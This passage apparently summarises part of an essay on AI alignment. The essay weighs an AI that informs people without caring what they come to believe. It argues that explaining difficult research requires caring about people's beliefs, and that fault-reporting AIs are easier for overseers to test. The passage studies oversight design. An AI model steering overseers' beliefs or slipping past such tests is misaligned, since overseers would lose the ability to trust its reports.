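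The essay also proposes an AI that gives people relevant information but has no stake in what they end up wanting. It describes this as attractive but questions whether such an AI could explain anything new and difficult. To do that well, the AI would have to notice where people were confused and plan how to help them understand, which means caring about what they end up believing. This problem is serious for an AI that has to explain its research but much smaller for one that only reports faults, because the overseers can decide for themselves how many faults it may miss and test whether it meets that standard.
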